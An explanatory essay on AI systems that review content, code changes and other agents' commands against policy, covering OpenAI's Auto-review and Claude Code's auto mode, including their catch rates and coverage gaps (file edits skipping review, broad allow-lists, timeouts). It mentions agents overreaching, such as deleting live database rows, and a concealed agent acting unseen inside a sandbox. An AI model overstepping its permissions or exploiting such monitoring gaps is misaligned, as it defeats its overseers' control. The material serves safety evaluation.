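# AI agents as policy reviewers: continuous enforcement, consistency and the loss of human judgement

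## What AI reviewers do, and the argument for relying on them

An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks a case against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person who can decide. The case may be a social media post, a user's account, a change to a company's software, or a command that another AI system has asked to run. Vendors also sell such systems as "oversight agents" or "guardian agents".

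Routine review means checking large numbers of ordinary cases against an existing policy. It doesn't include handling appeals or writing the policy. For years, simple software has done part of this work and people have done the rest. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take over much of the human share because they can apply a policy written in ordinary prose. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began testing such reviewers before it announced a smaller role for outside moderators in March 2026.

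### Three ordinary cases

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the manual for a language model that OpenAI built to classify content, includes a sample spam policy. In one example, a user reports a post as spam that reads "Check out my Shopify course: shopcoach.biz". The post gets the verdict INVALID, the policy's word for spam, under rule SP2.a, "cold promotion", which covers unsolicited advertising that isn't deceptive. The policy allows a message that thanks a new subscriber and offers a welcome guide, even though it also promotes something. If a message asks for a password on the pretext of a locked account, the policy requires an INVALID verdict and an escalation.

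In software companies, a colleague normally reads each change to the code before it goes live. Suppose an AI coding tool proposes to delete a function that no other part of the program uses. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's RADAR system handles such a change. Fixed checks first confirm that the change comes from an approved source and does not touch certain protected code. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. In some parts of the company, changes from tools with a good record must rank among the safest half of all changes, and those from other tools among the safest fifth. Finally, a language model examines the code and classifies each edit as a safe signal, such as the removal of unused code, or a risk signal, such as a logic error or a security hole. RADAR accepts the change only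 if every edit falls into a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If any check fails, the change goes to a human reviewer.

A newer use of AI reviewers is to check the actions of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can alter and whether it can reach the internet. If a task requires a download while network access is off, Codex must request approval, and in the ordinary mode it waits for the user to answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes an alternative in which a second agent receives the request and returns an approval or a denial with a reason. The command runs if approved, but after a denial Codex must find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user.

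Most actions never reach the reviewing agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing agent checked the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three.

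### How a language model reviews a case

The process starts with the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes a prompt made up of an instruction that sets the task and the form of the answer, the text of the policy, and the content. OpenAI advises operators to include definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short borderline examples. It also advises them to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", and to state which rule applies when two conflict. A policy of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) seems to work best in early testing, although the model can handle about 10,000.

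AI reviewers usually receive context along with the content they review. The template that Liu and colleagues print includes the post and the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The reviewer of Codex's actions gets the exact request and a condensed transcript of the session, which includes the user's messages and the results of earlier commands but leaves out Codex's hidden reasoning.

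From this input the model generates some reasoning and then a label, violation or no violation. The label has a probability attached, and the operator can set a threshold for acting on it. If *y* = 1 stands for a violation, the system treats the content as violating when

P(*y* = 1 | *q*) ≥ τ,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Operators choose τ by trying the model on cases for which they already have trusted answers.

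The output can also include a reason. One sample record in OpenAI's guide gives the verdict, the applicable rule numbers, a "high" confidence rating and one sentence explaining that the post compares a protected group to animals. A person can check such a record against the policy, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached the verdict. When Liu and colleagues trained models by rewarding only correct labels, explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly produced rationales to fit the label. To counter this, they added rewards for the quality of the reasoning.

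A verdict has no effect until other software acts on it by removing the post, merging the code or running the command. The operator decides which verdicts lead straight to action and which queue the case for human review. The operator can also write escalation into the policy, as the sample spam policy does for phishing.

### How this differs from fixed rules and trained classifiers

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Spotify, traces the older methods. The earliest tools searched for banned keywords or compared files with the digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. They caught exact matches but missed material that had been slightly altered. A rule against the phrase "Shopify course" would miss "Sh0pify course" and also block a customer's question about a Shopify course they had already paid for.

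Trained classifiers came next. People label thousands of examples according to a set of guidelines, and a model learns the patterns that distinguish violations from permitted content. It can then recognise variants that no keyword list contains. But the classifier never receives the policy text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it has to infer the policy from similarities among the labelled examples. If the platform changes its policy on advertising for courses, the classifier needs new labels and another round of training, whereas with a language model someone can edit the policy text.

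The older methods still have advantages. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and they are faster and cheaper to run. In some recent launches, it devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning. Many operators therefore combine the methods. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that language models typically handle grey-area cases, such as sarcasm or complex harassment, after smaller models have dealt with the rest.

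### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an acceptable case that the reviewer blocks or punishes. A false negative, or miss, is a violating or dangerous case that the reviewer lets through. The invented counts below show both for 1,000 reported posts, 100 of which break the policy.

| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks the policy | 90 (correct) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
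| Post is acceptable | 45 (false positives) | 855 (correct) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

This reviewer is right in 945 of 1,000 cases (94.5%), but it misses a tenth of the violations, and a third of the posts it blocks (45 of 135) are acceptable. A reviewer that allowed everything would be right 90% of the time.

Lowering the threshold τ catches more violations but also produces more false positives. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A wrongly blocked command may delay an agent briefly, while a harmful command that gets through may delete a customer's data.

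To fill in such a table, someone must establish the right answer for each case independently of the reviewer. The snapshot of Codex's actions gives only the column totals, 713 approvals and 7 denials, so it does not show how many of the approved actions a careful person would have stopped.

### How far a person takes part

The degree of human involvement in review is usually described in terms of a "loop". Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), define these terms by what causes the outcome. When a person is *in* the loop, no decision can be made without their contribution. A person *on* the loop is outside the normal process but can prevent, change or override the result. If nobody is in either position, the system decides alone. Human Rights Watch drew similar distinctions for weapons in 2012, using "out of the loop" for robots that select targets and use force without human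 input.

The meaning of "human-in-the-loop" varies, which makes claims of human oversight hard to compare. The European Union's expert group on AI defined it in 2019 as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A capability to intervene is closer to what Baum and Laux call being on the loop.

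Meta's code review uses all three arrangements. Riskier changes wait until a human reviewer accepts them. A change written by an automated tool that passes every check goes live after a delay, unless a person rejects it first. Some changes by human programmers go live at once and a colleague reads them afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) would class this arrangement as asynchronous, because the person can correct the result only later. Changes by human programmers that pass the strictest checks need no human review at any stage.

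The analyst firm Gartner (2025) divides what it calls guardian agents into three types. Reviewers check AI-generated output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what AI systems do so that a person or another AI can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions as they happen. Gartner uses these labels to describe a market, and one product may fit more than one of them.

### The argument in six premises

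Advocates of AI review usually begin from volume. Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), an opinion piece for the technology site SiliconANGLE, that people cannot supervise millions of automated decisions one at a time. In Kazim's proposal AI systems do the checking, while people set the standards and answer for failures. Volume explains why an organisation would want to automate review. To show that it loses little by doing so takes a longer argument:

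1. An AI reviewer does not tire and can look at every case.
2. It gives like cases like verdicts.
3. Good enforcement consists in applying the text of the policy uniformly.
4. The AI reviewer's mistakes are no worse than those of the people it replaces.
5. Nothing else of value happens when people review routine cases.
6. It is possible to recognise the cases that need a person and to send them to one.

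Therefore, human judgement can leave routine review without serious loss.

The conclusion applies only to routine review. Someone who accepts it can still want people to write the policy, as both Kazim and Meta do, and to hear appeals.

Premise 1 makes one claim about stamina and another about coverage. Adams and colleagues report that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Fatigue affects the quality of the reviews that do take place. Trębacz and colleagues observe that Codex users approve commands without fully understanding them, and that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had given standing permission to every command beginning with "python".

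Premise 2 is a factual claim that the machine behaves consistently. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists improved consistency among the benefits of its new systems. Premise 3 gives the reason consistency should count in the machine's favour. If two sellers post the same advertisement and only one loses an account, that seller has a fair complaint. Premise 3 goes further and treats good enforcement as nothing more than applying the text equally, so if a faithfully applied rule has a bad result, the fault is in the rule and its writers should fix it.

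Testing premise 4 means comparing AI reviewers with human reviewers, who also make mistakes, and "worse" has to cover both the number of mistakes and the harm they do. In Adams and colleagues' data, engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. However, RADAR selects changes for their low risk, so these figures do not compare it with human reviewers on the same work.

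Premise 5 is that the verdict is the only thing of value that review produces. If so, a machine that supplies the verdict replaces everything worth keeping. Advocates seldom state this premise outright, but they assume it when they describe routine review as a burden to remove. Meta, in a statement reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, called repetitive review of graphic content work that is "better-suited to technology". Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, note that AI moderation is proposed as a way to relieve pressure on moderators' time and mental health. Sparing people that work is a real benefit whether or not premise 5 is true.

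Premise 6 covers the cases that remain. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, describes a system that checks welfare applications and finds that an applicant's income records conflict with the income declared. The system should alert a human operator and, where necessary, hand the case over. For this to work, the software must detect that the case is unusual, and a person must have the time and the power to decide it. The Supervisor considers the common assumption that systems will hand over unusual cases too optimistic.

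## Does an AI reviewer enforce policy without fatigue or gaps?

Premise 1 contains two claims, and "continuous" can refer to either. One is continuous attention, which means that the thousandth case gets the same scrutiny as the first. The other is continuous coverage, which means that every case gets some scrutiny. For example, a security camera that runs all night but points only at the front door provides continuous attention but not continuous coverage.

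AI reviewers sustain attention well, although human fatigue explains less of their advantage than one might expect. Their coverage is weaker, as the coding agents whose details are public are designed to let most actions through without any review.

### How human attention declines over time

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in laboratory experiments published in 1948. Observers from the Royal Air Force spent two hours watching a clock hand that moved in regular steps, and were asked to report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. After about half an hour they began to miss more jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

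*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three early laboratories. At the start, observers caught between 67% and 85% of the signals. By the end of sessions lasting 80 and 120 minutes, two of the three groups caught slightly more than half. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

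A person who misses more signals has not necessarily become worse at recognising them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such judgements, treats each event as giving the observer an impression of some strength, with true signals stronger on average. The observer's sensitivity is

d′ = (μ_signal − μ_noise) / σ,

the distance between the average impression from a signal and the average impression from anything else, divided by the spread of those impressions. The observer reports a signal when the impression is stronger than some criterion, which works like the threshold τ in an AI reviewer. Misses rise if d′ falls, but they also rise if the observer starts to demand more evidence, and in that case false alarms fall too. Observers may also stop looking for stretches of the watch, which is hard to tell apart from the other two causes in the data. Klein and Feltmate conclude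 that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of measurement, though not all.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer and more mixed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real working conditions, with conflicting results. It then analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers the specialists detected did not change over 200 women's mammograms without a proper break, which took most of them more than two hours. They recalled fewer women for further tests, 3.24% by the end compared with 4.66% at the start, and because they still found just as many cancers, this meant fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

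These specialists set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. An earlier study in Norway found a small decline, with 5% fewer cancers detected over the first 100 cases, so the English result may not hold everywhere. But that result shows that skilled people can review cases for hours without missing more. Someone who has to answer prompts that interrupt other work has much less control over the pace.

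### The parole-board study

The most famous evidence on tired decision-makers is an Israeli parole study, which people often cite as a reason to hand decisions to software. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges on two parole boards made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

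Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges and makes them more likely to choose the easier option of refusing, which leaves things as they are. Favourable rulings took more effort. They lasted 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for refusals, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. The decline in favourable rulings persisted after controlling for the gravity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and access to a rehabilitation programme.

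The explanation works only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after accounting for legal representation, but they did not report whether it shrank.

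Scheduling offers another explanation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires and makes no errors. This judge has a rough time limit for each session, and will take a break rather than start a case that looks too long to finish. In one version of the simulation, with five minutes left, 12% of the cases that deserve a favourable ruling would still fit, against 46% of the others. Favourable rulings made up 36% of the total, so their share of the cases that the judge could still start would be

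(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13.

The judge postpones the longer case, which then opens the next session and raises the rate of favourable rulings after the break. The simulation produced a decline similar in shape and size to the real one, even with cases arriving in random order.

Glöckner's simulated judge needs some clue to how long the next case will take, such as the amount of paperwork. When he removed that foresight, a much smaller decline of roughly 15% remained. It came from a weak correlation between successive rulings and from Danziger and colleagues' decision to drop the last 5% of cases in each session. The simulation shows that the pattern could arise without fatigue, though it doesn't prove that the judges were immune to it. The original effect was also implausibly large. Glöckner puts it at 1.96 in standard units, whereas a joint experiment on mental depletion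 by 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Later studies have tried to avoid the problem of case order, with conflicting results. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* attributes poor lending decisions to fatigue among bank credit officers, whose cases came from an electronic queue that they could not influence. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, where calls reach the staff on duty more or less at random. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before the main analysis, predicting that tired nurses would give their own most common urgency rating more often and would rate cases as more urgent overall. They compared nurses nearing the end of a shift with colleagues who had just started, and calls before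 breaks with calls after them. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as they were if it had the predicted effect.

Fatigue is therefore a risk in some kinds of human review, but not necessarily in all. The argument for AI reviewers needs evidence from the tasks they would take over.

### People and an AI reviewer on the same commands

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most direct comparison. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", a separate AI reviewer decides instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the tests that led the company to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

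Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester blocked.

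| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the AI reviewer and a human tester would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with the AI reviewer alone to 89.6%. Even that small gain depends on people judging for themselves, and in practice they tend to defer to a machine's advice. The testers also stopped only 5% of the commands that the AI reviewer let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

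Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This supports the claim that an AI reviewer does not tire. But fatigue explains only a small part of the difference between testers and auto mode, because even early in a session testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through prompts fastest were the most likely to reach 50.

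Habit seems a better explanation for the low starting rate. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. People appear to use their judgement when deciding the direction of the work, and to stop reading when asked to approve another routine command.

The testers in the experiment were not working on their own projects and had none of their own data at risk, so they may have paid less attention than a developer would at work. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Either way, the study compares an AI reviewer with people who click out of habit, so it does not show how many commands a security engineer would catch if given time to read each one.

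The planted commands were all dangerous, so the experiment also did not measure false positives. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Other figures suggest that auto mode does not block indiscriminately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff.

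Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It used a language model to grade them for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level tested.

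These results point the same way as the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. A model did the grading, so any systematic error in its judgement could affect the comparison. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they cannot show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use.

### Harder cases and high-stakes changes

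The commands in the August experiment were clearly dangerous. Real agents more often cause trouble by going too far with a legitimate task, for example by deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. For its March account, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code attempted something dangerous that went beyond the user's instructions. Auto mode let 17% of them through.

That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the result is compatible with the 11% that auto mode missed in August, but also with a rate almost three times as high. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found some cases when an employee caught the danger and refused the action, and the others came to light afterwards.

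The 17% miss rate partly reflects a choice about how often to interrupt people. Auto mode makes a quick first check, then reasons more carefully about whatever that check flags. The quick check missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but on its own it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second check cut false positives to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised it, an error that freedom from fatigue would not prevent.

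In its March account, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. The August announcement reports much more favourable results but still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

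Human review added only six catches in one experiment, but this advice still makes sense if careful reviewers perform much better than the testers did. That is plausible, particularly for someone who knows the system and expects the change, but none of Anthropic's published tests measures it. An organisation that has a person review such changes should therefore give that person few enough to read properly. Sending the same person hundreds of routine prompts a day would recreate the conditions under which the testers failed.

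### Most actions never reach the reviewer

An AI reviewer can catch policy violations only in the actions it receives. OpenAI's reviewer may perform equally well at any hour, but in the snapshot of Codex's work it examined only 720 of 10,000 actions.

The other 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, so they were still under some control. This is a sensible division of labour, because a fixed technical barrier is more predictable than a model's judgement and costs almost nothing to run. But an agent can still do damage within the sandbox, for instance by spoiling files it has permission to edit. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent deliberately hiding its aims could act there without the reviewer ever seeing it.

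Replacing the human reviewer with an AI one did not change this coverage. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and in manual mode the same 720 actions would have gone to the user. But Codex now stops for a person about 200 times less often, which makes it practical to leave it working alone for long periods.

Published catch rates therefore need careful reading. On artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overreached, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions in three categories of attack, in which hostile text tried to redirect the agent. These rates apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. If a proportion *c* of all dangerous actions reaches it, and it blocks a proportion *r* of those, then it stops

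*c* × *r*

of the dangerous actions overall. With *r* at 90.3% and *c* at one half, for example, it would stop about 45%. The snapshot does not supply *c*, because it counts all actions and not just the dangerous ones. If the sandbox works well, most dangerous actions will have to cross its boundary and *c* will be high. That depends on how each organisation has set up its sandbox, so a catch rate measured at OpenAI cannot simply carry over to another company.

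Claude Code has a similar structure. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the user's project. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect and undo such edits with version control, which records successive versions of a project's files. The AI reviewer checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

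An independent test suggests that the exemption for file edits can matter a great deal. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the agent's authority unclear. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 81% of dangerous actions got through across 128 scenarios in deploying and running software. Many risky changes bypassed the reviewer because the agent made them by editing files.

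Neither this figure nor the 11% from the August experiment is an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work. The first comes from scenarios built to be difficult, and from a version of auto mode that Anthropic has since revised. The August experiment used obvious dangers and placed every one of them in front of the reviewer. The gap between the two results shows how much the measured miss rate depends on the choice of cases and on whether the test includes actions that skip review.

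### Allow-lists, outages, updates and missing context

Users create some gaps in coverage. An allow-list names commands that may run without approval, and people tired of prompts tend to make theirs very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one very broad rule. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for programming languages such as Python that in practice permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

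Auto mode closes part of this gap. While running, it ignores the broadest permission rules, so the commands they cover go to the AI reviewer, but it keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. An AI reviewer can therefore extend coverage, since in many sessions no one was checking commands at all. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete. OpenAI advises users to permit precise commands, because a broad rule can remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to enforce.

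A reviewer that runs as an online service may respond too late or not at all, so the operator must decide in advance whether actions then wait or go ahead. Waiting stops work, while going ahead leaves policy unenforced until the fault is fixed, possibly for every user at once. When a review in Codex times out, the software reports this separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Neither OpenAI's documentation nor Anthropic's two accounts give the share of reviews that fail this way, so the size of this gap is unclear.

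An update may also change the reviewer's verdicts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat within a session, but the reviewer itself has since changed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode against simulated attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version missed 7%, compared with 12% for the old one. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Despite the overall improvement, an organisation that had relied on the old version to stop a particular kind of action could have lost that protection without noticing.

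Updates also quickly make published comparisons outdated. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. By the time Anthropic published the figures in August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much the reviewers themselves help, since attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with auto mode off. Operators who want to know how their current reviewer behaves need to repeat their own tests after each update.

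Finally, a reviewer may lack the information it needs to judge an action. Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a file could influence the verdict. When Anthropic tried including them, the reviewer did worse on cases where the agent had overreached.

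Claude Code's reviewer does not see the results of earlier commands, so it can lack facts it needs to judge an action. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to cancel a job, and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123. If the user never gave that ID, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. OpenAI's reviewer sees the results of earlier commands and can also look up further information before it decides, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does so.

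## What consistency means, and how consistent AI reviewers are

Premise 2 is that an AI reviewer decides similar cases the same way. "Consistency" can also mean something easier to achieve, such as giving the same post the same verdict twice, ignoring a trivial change of wording, or reaching the same verdict as another model. None of these shows that two users who did the same thing will be treated the same.

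Engineers can make a reviewer give the same decision every time it sees identical input, if the operator accepts the drawbacks. They can reduce its sensitivity to wording but not eliminate it, and they can prevent its decisions from shifting between versions only by keeping the old version. They cannot determine through engineering which cases count as alike, because that is a question about the policy.

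### Four kinds of consistency

Repeatability means giving the same verdict each time the identical case comes up. The simplest way to get it is to store every verdict and look it up next time. A system that had blocked "Check out my Shopify course" once would then block it every time, but it might allow "Take a look at my Shopify course" because it has no stored verdict for that sentence.

A reviewer is stable if irrelevant rewording or reordering does not change its verdict. Two models can each be stable and still disagree. One might apply the rule against cold promotion to any unsolicited mention of a paid course, and another only to messages that name a price. Each would still interpret the rule the same way however the seller phrased the advertisement.

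If different models, or successive versions of one model, reach the same verdicts, an operator can replace the reviewer without changing how the policy is enforced. But models can agree and all be unfair. Because they have learned from similar text, they might all flag an insult in one dialect and allow its equivalent in another.

Like treatment means that cases get the same verdict if they differ only in irrelevant ways. Two sellers with different names, products and follower counts should both have their posts removed if both advertised to strangers. Like treatment is harder to test than the other properties because someone must first decide which differences are relevant.

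A reviewer that approves everything has all four properties. It never contradicts itself, and its verdicts don't depend on wording. But it is useless because it misses every violation. It lacks fidelity, which is agreement between a reviewer's verdicts and what the policy, properly understood, requires.

### Noise and bias

Noise is unwanted variation in verdicts, while bias is error in one direction that repeats across cases. For judgements on a numerical scale, the two add up exactly:

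mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements around their average. Suppose the right premium for an insurance policy is $10,000, and four underwriters quote $9,000, $11,000, $13,000 and $15,000. In thousands of dollars, their errors are −1, 1, 3 and 5. The average error is 2, so bias² is 4. The quotes average 12 and have a variance of 5, so noise² is 5. The mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 9 + 25) / 4 = 9, which equals bias² plus noise².

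If the company replaces the underwriters with a formula that always quotes $13,000, its quotes become perfectly consistent, with no noise. But the bias is 3 and the mean squared error is still 9, so the quotes are no more accurate than before.

In *Noise*, a 2016 article for *Harvard Business Review*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors called freedom from noise the key advantage of algorithms, since a formula always returns the same output for the same input. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar case for government agencies in *Governing by Algorithm? No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias* (2022). Both arguments apply better to a fixed formula than to a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

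### How much people vary

In 2015 Kahneman presented a series of cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*. He measured their disagreement by taking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two, as he explains in an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The company's executives expected a difference of about 10%. The median difference was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, which discusses the later book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein. At that difference, if one underwriter asks for $10,000, another might ask for about $17,600. Claims adjusters who valued identical claims differed by 43%.

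Everyone in the audit priced the same cases, so the variation cannot come from differences between customers. In American asylum cases, each applicant normally gets one judge, so studies of these decisions rely on courts assigning cases more or less at random. Over many cases, each judge should then see a similar mix.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. The study also covered 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, who hear many claims before those claims reach a court. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to up to 68%.

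The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) later tried to separate the judge's influence from other factors. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) drew on 595,795 applications and controlled for variables such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependants. It estimated that the same representative applicant's chance of success would vary by 47 percentage points between judges for claims first filed with the Department of Homeland Security, and by 57 points for claims first raised in court. GAO had no data on the facts and merits of individual claims, so part of those gaps may be legitimate, but they seem too large for differences in merit to explain fully.

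Individual judges also vary. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared decisions in similar cases and found that most judges reached the same outcome as in their own earlier decisions 60% to 80% of the time. Different judges agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. The cases were similar but not identical, so some of the differences may have been justified.

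An AI reviewer could therefore be far from perfect and still be less noisy than people in these jobs. People may be less noisy in routine review, though, where many cases are much simpler than an asylum claim.

### Why the same model can give two answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model has to choose between "violation" and "no violation", and "violation" leads by *d* points, then at temperature *T*

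P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

If the score for "violation" is 0.2 higher than the alternative's, the model chooses "violation" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.1. At zero, it always chooses the token with the higher score.

Operators who want repeatable verdicts therefore often set the temperature to zero. The answers can still vary, because the scores themselves can change slightly. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

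Because of rounding, the last digits of the scores can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this order can change with the size of the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher. A reviewer that writes out its reasoning before its verdict may then follow a different line of reasoning from that token onwards.

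In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the problem to batching. They ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They then rewrote the basic routines for adding and multiplying so that the order of operations no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 runs gave the same completion.

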